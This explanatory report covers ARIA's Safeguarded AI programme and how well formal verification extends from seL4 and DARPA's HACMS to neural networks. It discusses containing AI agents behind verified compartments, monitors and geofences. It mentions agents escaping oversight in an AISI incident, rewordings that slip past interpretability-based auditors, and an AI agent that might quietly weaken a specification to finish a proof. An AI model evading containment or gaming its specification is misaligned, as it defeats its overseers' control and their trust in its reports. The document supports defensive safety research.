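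His forecast was reasonable for proof-writing, because METR mainly measures software work and writing a formal proof is much like writing a program that a computer can check. Ammann later gave an example in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. A team used general-purpose AI that had no special training in proofs to translate the widely used compression library zlib into the proof language Lean. They then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

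The forecast is less convincing for controllers that are easy to verify. A general model may help researchers train one, but somebody still has to decide to train it and pay for the work, and companies that sell general-purpose assistants have little obvious reason to do so.

### Open models and the industrial projects

By April 2025, nine teams had begun work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA planned a second round to put systems into real use. Early in 2026 it cancelled that round and turned to cybersecurity, though it let the existing projects finish and considered extending a few.

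Besides the speed of progress, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* cites the agency's conclusion that companies would not keep the riskiest models closed. The industrial projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI than a general chat service, but that would reduce the danger only if those models stayed closed. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a gatekeeper. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3, a capable hacking model, supports ARIA's conclusion.

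The spread of open-weight models weakens the case for gatekeepers as a way of containing AI everywhere, but a company could still use one to make its own AI reliable. A grid operator, for example, could put a gatekeeper around its AI controller regardless of which models criminals have downloaded.

ARIA (2026) reported on 30 April that Dalrymple had handed the programme over to Ammann after almost three years as director and was staying on as technical adviser. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann confirmed that the £18 million had gone to the tools. She wrote that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

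Ammann cites METR and Epoch AI on the pace of progress but offers no comparable evidence about international politics. Her judgement is still plausible, because nothing reported about the White House accord that six technology companies signed four months later amounts to a gatekeeper.

### A common language for mixed systems

Ammann's plan has two parts, tools and applications. ARIA now calls the applications "Technical Area 2", a label it used for machine learning until the change. Work on the tools begins with theory.

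The theory teams want a mathematical language for systems that combine several kinds of behaviour. In a power grid, a switch is either open or closed, voltage changes continuously, demand is partly random, and a neural network may control some of the equipment. Engineers already have languages for each of these, such as differential equations for voltage and Markov processes for random events. Picking only one would limit what people could model later, so Ammann wants a framework in which experts can express and combine all of them.

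She is betting on category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things relate and fit together. It can treat electronic circuits, the structure of a program and several kinds of engineering model as diagrams of the same general type. The framework also has to cover both risks with a known probability and situations where nobody can give one.

A specification in this language could compare the risk with the AI system to the risk without it. Suppose a grid has a 1% chance of a blackout on a winter evening without AI. The specification might allow the AI to raise that chance by at most 0.1 percentage points. An absolute limit of 0.5% would be impossible to meet if the AI could not prevent at least half of those blackouts.

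Ammann's most ambitious comparison for this work is with Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the foundation of the database language SQL. SQL became important because many people used it, so this work would need wide use as well as a sound definition.

### A proof store for AI agents

Today's proof software is designed for people, who mostly work on text files. Ammann wants a database for large numbers of AI agents. It would store programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects, so that an agent could find everything that depends on a particular assumption.

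The database could accept a new claim only if it came with a valid proof. Every theorem in it would be true, provided the proof checker and the basic axioms are sound. When an agent added something, the database would check only what the addition affected.

Each agent would work on its own copy and merge the results later. Suppose one agent proves that a water tank can't overflow if the pump delivers at most 10 litres a second, while another updates the pump's limit to 12. Ordinary version-control software might merge the two text files without a warning because the agents changed different lines. The planned database would report that the assumption behind the proof no longer holds.

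The database would also store neural certificates and any counterexamples that disproved earlier attempts. Agents could then use a failed certificate in their next search instead of repeating the mistake.

### People, specifications and institutions

If AI agents write the proofs and a machine checks them, people can focus on the specifications and assumptions. Other funded teams are designing ways to do this. An auditing tool might alert an engineer to loopholes such as the empty water tank in the previous section. Ammann also wants tools that help people put unstated requirements into words, and monitors that check the world model while a system runs.

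Another group studies questions that are partly social or legal, such as whether an added blackout risk of 0.1 percentage points is acceptable. A hospital may answer differently from a factory, so the researchers look for fair ways to combine such views, even when people are unsure of their own preferences.

A regulator also has to know that a proof applies to the system being sold, but the company may not want to reveal its design. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, let someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Ammann thinks they could help with this but need more work first.

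### Teams that build and a team that attacks

On 20 May 2026, ARIA published a call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offering £20 million for security software with machine-checked proofs. According to ARIA, such software is rare mainly because it is expensive to produce. Proving the correctness of seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. ARIA is betting that AI will make this far cheaper. On a benchmark it cites, general models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in the proof language Dafny but only 27% of those in Lean, so the savings may depend heavily on the tools a team uses.

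ARIA calls the developers Blue Teams, and they work in eight-week cycles. For six weeks, a Blue Team builds a component and proves that it meets a specification. An independent Red Team, which can watch the work, then spends a week trying to break in. In the last week, the Blue Team studies the Red Team's report and chooses its next target. ARIA expects each Blue Team to employ two to four people and spend up to £200,000 on computing per cycle.

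The attacks test the specification and the developers' assumptions about attackers, which the proof relies on but does not verify. ARIA also requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can look for errors.

The short cycles suit a period of rapid progress because a team can choose a harder target as AI improves, but they are less useful for finding out whether a component will keep working through years of updates and daily use.

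### The verified firewall

Dalrymple's leading idea for demonstrating the tools was a formally verified firewall. A firewall controls which messages may enter or leave a network. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires, which exposes them to attackers. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had already shown in its HACMS programme that verified software could withstand expert attackers.

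ARIA has not published a full design for such a firewall. A water company that controls a distant pump from its main office could, for example, put a small verified device in front of the pump. Its specification might be that a message reaches the pump only if an authorised computer sent it, nobody altered it on the way and it has a permitted form. A proof would cover every possible sequence of messages, including malformed ones. The pump could keep its old software, which is a great advantage because the company can rarely shut the system down.

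ARIA's call also describes a related product, a verified control program for WireGuard, which makes encrypted connections between devices. The program would decide which devices may connect and send each of them the right keys and settings. The developers would have to prove that only authorised devices can find and reach a protected machine, and that this stays true as people add devices, change keys or withdraw access. For example, if a company withdrew a contractor's access, the contractor's laptop could no longer use its old settings to get in. The proof would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that the company has correctly identified each device.

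Neither product would stop an attacker who had taken over an authorised computer from misusing its access. ARIA expressly excludes deception, wrong settings, tampering with suppliers' software and physical attacks. It estimates that the attacks it does address cause 30% to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyber-attacks, and that a complete solution to them would be worth about £1 trillion a year or more. That figure is a poor guide to the value of a few verified components. Criminals blocked from one route may also switch to another, such as weak passwords or deception.

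A firewall also does a different job from a gatekeeper. It protects infrastructure from intruders, including AI agents, but does not make an authorised AI system safe. If the water company let an AI system run the pump, the firewall would pass on a correctly formed command from that system even if the command would flood a street. A gatekeeper would have to predict what the command would do to the water.

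### What the teams have produced

The theory is furthest along. In August 2026 ARIA listed 22 theory projects, 15 of them still active. One of the active projects is Alessandro Abate's, whose work on neural certificates the previous section described. Together the teams are supposed to produce a dissertation-length definition of the new languages.

Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a funded project, published a paper in April 2026 on combining Lyapunov functions, which certify that a system settles into a stable state. Two machines that are stable separately may become unstable when connected. Capucci and Myers prove something about each part under stated assumptions about the others. If this works for large systems, engineers could reuse the proof for a pump in every network that contains one. The work is still mathematical, and a water company could not yet use it as a tool.

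In one of the industrial projects, the start-up HASH leads a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of its processes and identified promising uses for safeguarded AI. It is working with industrial partners on products. ARIA has not reported any measured improvement in costs or deliveries, so the work so far is useful groundwork for a demonstration.

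By November 2026, ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, an average of £2.75 million each. It had originally expected to fund three to six Blue Teams and one Red Team. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA does not mention a firewall in its summary, so it is unclear whether anyone is building Dalrymple's example. The first teams were due to start on 1 September, so the first attack reports would have been due in late October, but in November ARIA described only the projects' aims.

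### What remains unfunded

ARIA has not spent its money quite as the original plan suggested. The table gives the amounts it has announced for several parts of the programme, including the call for the database and the interfaces, which Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) advertised.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning grant, moved to tools | £18 million |
| Preparing machine-learning proposals | up to £1 million |
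| Database and interfaces, 2025 call | £14.2 million |
| Eight cybersecurity projects | £22 million |

These amounts add up to £55.2 million, which would leave less than £4 million of the £59 million for 22 theory projects, nine application teams and the social research. That seems too little, so probably either some of the amounts overlap or ARIA awarded less than it offered.

In May 2026 the tools were fully funded, but ARIA still had money to allocate for applications. It has since reopened the cybersecurity call, with a deadline of 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. In December ARIA was still accepting proposals but had not set a date for the next review. It expects to fund only a few more projects and may fund none in a given round.

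The cybersecurity projects have to finish by the end of November 2027, and ARIA planned for them to last 10 to 15 months. A team that starts after January 2027 will have less than the shortest planned period, enough for about five cycles. Ammann still lists energy grids, medical devices and transport as later applications, but they have no funding round of their own. She has left open whether ARIA will hold another round in 2027. ARIA will also have to find somebody to maintain the open-source tools after the programme ends.

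### A sound decision and a smaller aim

The decision to stop the machine-learning competition looks sound. ARIA acted on evidence from several models and stopped before committing £18 million to a team it no longer thought it needed. Stopping also required Dalrymple to admit that his forecast had been wrong. The applicants lost months of work, but awarding the grant for their sake would have been a poor use of public money. Better proof tools will still be useful if AI progress slows.

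Cybersecurity is a sensible place to use them. AI's hacking abilities are improving fast, and a software component is much easier to describe mathematically than a hospital. Teams can also learn within weeks whether their work survives an attack.

However, ARIA has largely given up its most distinctive aim, which was to limit what a powerful AI system could do even if nobody could trust or understand it. The revised programme mostly uses AI to strengthen other systems. Ammann acknowledges that the benefit still depends partly on how reliable and well aligned the AI is, and she does not assume that frontier models will remain steerable through 2030. Faster AI progress led ARIA to do less work on containing powerful systems, even though it makes containment more urgent.

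Dalrymple's own model partly justifies the change of course. If competitors expect superhuman AI within a few years, few of them will agree to spend a decade on a safer route, however good the demonstration is. He had also said in January 2026 that controlling and limiting the damage was the next best course. ARIA has not abandoned containment entirely, since one of the cybersecurity projects deals with AI agents, and Ammann's plan still includes controllers with verified backups as a later application.

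Cancelling the entire second industrial round is harder to defend. ARIA's argument about open models does not apply to an operator that wants to make its own AI reliable, and no one has answered the original objection that companies would never use a safeguarded system. A single industrial project on the scale of a Blue Team, costing about £3 million or 5% of the programme's budget, could have tested that objection. ARIA could still fund one in 2027, but the team would have less than a year to get a safeguarded system into real use.

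## What have other state-funded programmes proved, and does proof scale to modern AI?

ARIA's plan to protect infrastructure with verified software builds on work that other governments paid for. In the US, DARPA's HACMS programme used such software to keep expert attackers from taking over a drone and a helicopter. Part of the protection came from seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers at NICTA, a state-funded Australian centre, had proved correct in 2009. People wrote all of this software line by line, which is not how neural networks are made. Proofs about neural networks have so far covered much smaller systems than the ones governments worry about.

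### Attacking a helicopter's software

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes tests on a small open-source quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. DARPA had a Red Team of professional hackers try to break into both aircraft, first with the original software in place and then as the researchers replaced it. The hackers had the full source code and six weeks for each attempt.

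The hackers easily took control of the original quadcopter in flight by connecting to it, telling it to ignore its operator and crashing the operator's computer.

The researchers then rewrote much of the software and proved that the quadcopter's programs could not misuse memory, as many attacks depend on them doing. They also proved that the quadcopter would ignore any malformed or unauthorised message, and that every valid message it received would eventually reach the motor controller, although an enemy could still jam the radio. The hackers spent another six weeks on this version and failed to break in.

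DARPA made the next test harder by letting the hackers start inside one computer on each aircraft. That computer now ran seL4, which divided it into two compartments. One held the verified code that talked to the ground station, and the other held ordinary Linux with an unverified camera program. The hackers had full control of the Linux compartment but couldn't get out of it on either aircraft. When they attacked the quadcopter during a flight, they destroyed the camera program, but the aircraft flew on normally. The helicopter also flew with the new software, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

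In the last phase, the researchers added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides the other software to keep the helicopter inside a set area. Neither a maintenance worker who loaded malicious software nor an infected camera could make the helicopter leave that area. The geofence resembles a simple version of the gatekeeper in Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, and it works partly because engineers can easily state where an aircraft may fly.

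Launchbury and Richards worked at DARPA, so they had a reason to present the programme favourably. The programme's rules excluded physical attacks and assumed the hardware worked correctly. Still, the hackers knew more than most real attackers would, and their failure is good evidence that the proofs covered the properties that mattered.

### What seL4 cost per line

An operating system's kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a single mistake in it can undermine everything else on the computer. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the C code of their kernel, seL4, always does what its specification says. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that maintains the kernel, the proof is 200,000 lines long and covers 7,500 of the lines of C.

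Klein and colleagues give the effort in person-years. The table converts it to hours at 1,760 per person-year and to dollars at $350,000 per person-year, the Institute for Progress's estimate for a technical employee at the US testing centre. The table calculates effort per line by dividing the work of writing the kernel by 8,700 lines and the proof work by 7,500.

| Work | Person-years | Time per line | Cost per line |
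|---|---|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 | 27 minutes | about $90 |
| Proof specific to seL4 | 11 | 2.6 hours | about $510 |
| All proof work, including new tools | 20 | 4.7 hours | about $930 |
| Expected proof work for a similar kernel | 6 | 1.4 hours | about $280 |

The proof was therefore five to ten times as expensive as the program. It was still cheap compared with a demanding security certification, which provides less assurance and costs $10,000 a line by an industry rule of thumb that Klein and colleagues cite. But at $280 a line, verifying a system of 10 million lines would cost $2.8 billion, and probably more because its parts would interact.

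The proof also revealed mistakes that testing had missed. Students' projects and other use of the kernel had revealed 16 defects before the researchers began checking the C code in earnest. The proof revealed another 144, many of them simple typing errors.

Changing a verified program can also take a lot of work. When the team added several large features to the kernel, updating the proof took another 1.5 to 2 person-years. This would be a bigger problem for neural networks, because retraining one can change every weight at once.

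### What it means to verify a neural network

A verifier usually has to prove that a neural network *f* maps every input *x* in a region *X* to an output *f*(*x*) in a permitted set *Y*. A standard example is ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. *X* might contain every situation in which another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and *Y* might exclude the advice that no turn is needed.

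A tiny network shows how a verifier works and why the computation required rises. It has one input, *x*, between −1 and 1, and two neurons. One neuron outputs *x* if *x* is positive, the other outputs −*x* if *x* is negative, and each outputs 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and we want to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5.

Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so a quick calculation shows only that the total is at most 2. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. The second neuron outputs 0 when *x* is positive, and the first outputs 0 when *x* is negative. The total is at most 1 in both cases, which completes the proof.

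Every neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases a verifier must check. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so in the worst case there are 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Good verifiers calculate bounds tight enough to rule out huge numbers of cases at once, but no known method is fast on every network. Researchers can turn difficult logic puzzles into neural networks, so a verifier that was always fast would solve those puzzles quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

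### How large are the networks?

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. In 2025, 8 teams took part on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, there were 11 teams and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table shows some of the networks from 2026.

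| Network | Weights | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | Variants of a sentence stay in the same category |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is safe in a given set of situations |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to a picture's pixels do not change its label |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them do not change the label |

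A frontier model with a trillion weights would be about 7,000 times the size of VGGNet-16. That ratio understates the gap, because some of the VGGNet-16 problems vary only one pixel. The vision transformers are a more relevant comparison, since frontier language models use the same basic design. The designers of these vision transformers had to make them shallow and narrow so that the verifiers had a chance of succeeding, and a frontier model would be more than 10 million times as large as they are. VGGNet-16 has been the largest network in the competition since 2022.

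Within these limits the tools do well. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. But the entrants voted on which problems counted in that track, so the 94% doesn't measure how well a verifier would do on a network an official picked.

Even small networks can be difficult to verify. To prepare one set of problems, a researcher ran α,β-CROWN 60,000 times on image classifiers, and 5% of the runs hit the 1,000-second time limit. These classifiers had been specially trained to be easier to verify, which can reduce accuracy. One of them labelled 57% of ordinary test pictures correctly, on a standard set where good classifiers exceed 95%. The tool could prove for only 35% of the pictures that this classifier would still be right if each pixel's brightness changed by about 3%.

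In the sentence filter, the proof covers only part of the system. A language model turns a sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network uses them to decide, for example, whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human. The verifier proves that the small network gives the right answer throughout a region of these numbers that contains several rewordings of the question. The proof does not cover the language model, which could turn an unusual wording into numbers outside that region.

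### Why language models are harder still

For a picture, researchers can define a region by letting each pixel vary a little. A useful region of text is much harder to define. *X* could include every prompt up to a certain length, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^47 prompts of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try all of them in the worst case. To do better, it needs a set of prompts with a structure it can exploit, such as all sentences that follow a particular grammar.

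Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verified something narrower. Safety researchers often study a language model by training a second network, with features that people can label, to imitate one of its layers. An auditor might see a feature labelled "cultivating a pathogen" and block the request. In one example, replacing a word with a synonym changed the leading features to ones about workplace culture, so the auditor would have let the reworded request through.

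Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to bound how far the imitation could differ from the real layer when words are replaced with synonyms. For an early layer of GPT-2, a model from 2019, the difference was no bigger than the changes the synonyms themselves caused in the model. The difference was much larger in later layers. When the researchers retrained the imitation of one layer with verification in mind, the proven limit fell by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive the rewording.

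They could not verify a whole language model. They hope to check each layer separately and then show that everything one layer can produce falls within the range for which they verified the next. In GPT-2, the ranges they can handle are still too small, by a factor of five at one layer. Success would prove that the readable network is a faithful copy, but not that the model's answers are harmless.

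### Public money for AI that learns

DARPA has also funded research on systems that contain neural networks. Teams in its Assured Autonomy programme, announced in 2017, combined design-stage proofs with checks during operation, on the assumption that the proofs alone would not be enough because both the system and its surroundings change. In one demonstration, a neural network steered a taxiing aircraft using camera images while separate monitors checked for unsafe behaviour. The monitors kept the aircraft safe even when the network had defects, so the team did not need to prove the network correct.

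For a problem in the 2026 competition that involves such a network, the researchers trained a second neural network to generate the pictures, because nobody can define every picture that a camera on a taxiway might take. The second network takes four numbers as input: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading angle and two that stand for other conditions. A verifier can cover every combination of these numbers, but the result applies to a real aircraft only if the generated pictures cover what its camera would see.

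DARPA's AI Quantified programme, announced in 2024, investigates whether mathematics can guarantee what generative AI systems, such as chatbots, will be able to do and when they will fail. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* criticises current tests for resembling quizzes for people, even though an AI system's answer may change if someone rewords the question. NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* explains that some teams develop the theory and others evaluate it at scale. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* states that Kitware, a software company, leads the testing.

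A successful result might guarantee that a model solves at least 95% of a certain type of problem, however people word the problems. This would be very useful to an army that wanted to rely on the model. But it would only guarantee competence, and a model can be competent at something its owner never wanted it to do.

The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme takes a broader approach, paying university researchers to design learning systems whose safety they can establish rigorously, including in situations unlike the training data. The foundation planned to spend $20 million with two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and the programme awarded $10.9 million in its first round in 2023. At that scale, it supports separate research projects rather than an attempt to verify a large model.

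Some of AISI's research grants fund theoretical work on alignment, with support from Canada's AI safety institute and others. Researchers in this area look for proofs about how to train or supervise an AI system. One idea is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person who knows less than they do judges them. A dishonest debater can make an argument so complicated that finding the mistake would take an impractical amount of computing. In 2025 Irving, then at AISI, and two colleagues designed a form of debate that, under certain assumptions, lets an honest debater win with about as much computing as its opponent.

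A proof like this avoids the problem of size because it concerns the rules of the debate, not the weights of a particular network. But it depends on training producing debaters that play well, and on the assumptions holding for real questions. Researchers can test both conditions only by experiment.

### Machines that write proofs

Labour made up most of the cost of verifying seL4, so AI could make such proofs far cheaper. AI has improved quickly at mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the questions into formal language. A year later, a system from the company Harmonic solved five of the six, with proofs that a computer could check. DARPA's expMath programme aims to speed up mathematical research by developing an AI collaborator for mathematicians.

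Results for software vary more. In the 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, general-purpose models did much better in Dafny than in Lean, and a verification tool for Rust fell in between at 44%. Dafny automates much of the reasoning, whereas Lean usually needs the steps spelled out. On an older set of Dafny tasks, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Most of these tasks are short compared with a kernel, but the verified version of the compression library zlib that Ammann described shows that AI can also handle widely used software.

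AI can also build the verifiers. A two-person team used Anthropic's Claude to write Vibecheck in two months, and the program came second in the 2026 competition, against tools that other teams had been developing for years. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner.

Eight of the 13 tools in the competition, not including Vibecheck, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

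### The work that remains for people

In all these software tasks, somebody has already written the specification. Writing it used to be a small part of the work. The seL4 team spent about four person-months on its main specification, equal to 3% of the 11 person-years it spent on the proof. If AI did 99% of the proof work, the remaining 1% would take about six person-weeks, and writing the specification would take roughly three times as long.

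A software specification can have the same kind of loophole as the rule that an empty water tank satisfied. If a program only has to return a list in ascending order, it can always return an empty one, so the specification must also require the result to contain the same items as the original. The theorem about zlib, that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data, would also hold for a program that never made the file smaller.

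Larger systems make loopholes harder to notice. Fisher and colleagues compare the seL4 kernel with CompCert, a verified compiler, which translates code into instructions for a processor. One sentence can describe a correct compiler: the translated program must behave like the original. Nobody can describe a correct kernel so briefly, because its many functions affect each other. A specification for a hospital's appointment system would have to include rules that staff follow but have never written down.

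AI can help by running examples through a draft specification and asking the user about the results. For instance, it could show the hospital that two patients might get the same appointment and ask whether that is allowed. But a person still has to check the specification, and AI could produce specifications faster than anyone can read them.

Automating the proof may also remove a useful check. While Klein and colleagues worked on the first stage of their proof, they made about 300 changes to the main specification and 200 to a more detailed one. About half of these changes dealt with mistakes in the algorithms or design, and the rest made the proof easier. An AI agent told to finish a proof might weaken the specification to make its task easier and not mention it. Developers should therefore let agents change programs and proofs freely, but require a person to approve every change to a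 specification or an assumption.

CompCert shows that this care reduces errors. Researchers tested compilers with randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs, a few of them in CompCert. Those few were in an unproved part of the compiler and in the compiler's description of the hardware. About six years of processor time spent testing the verified part found no wrong translations.

### What a government could ask for today

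A government can already ask for proofs about the software around an AI system, small neural networks with a clearly defined job, and particular outputs of a frontier model, such as a program. Nobody can yet prove how a frontier model will behave across all the questions people might ask it. That would require verifiers that can handle far larger networks, and a formal definition of acceptable behaviour in a conversation. Faster computers might help verifiers handle larger networks but would do little to help define acceptable behaviour.

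The compartments on the HACMS aircraft suggest how a proof can help with an AI system that nobody can verify. An operator could run an AI agent in one compartment, as DARPA did with the Linux system, and keep the controls of a pump or a generator in another. If the agent then failed or turned hostile, it could not alter those controls. A verified monitor like the geofence could check the few commands the agent is allowed to send.

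This would prevent escapes that exploit bugs in the isolation software, but it would not control what an agent does through a connection its operator has opened. In AISI's July 2026 incident, the agents reached outsiders over internet access that AISI had deliberately given them, so even a perfectly verified kernel would have let that traffic through.
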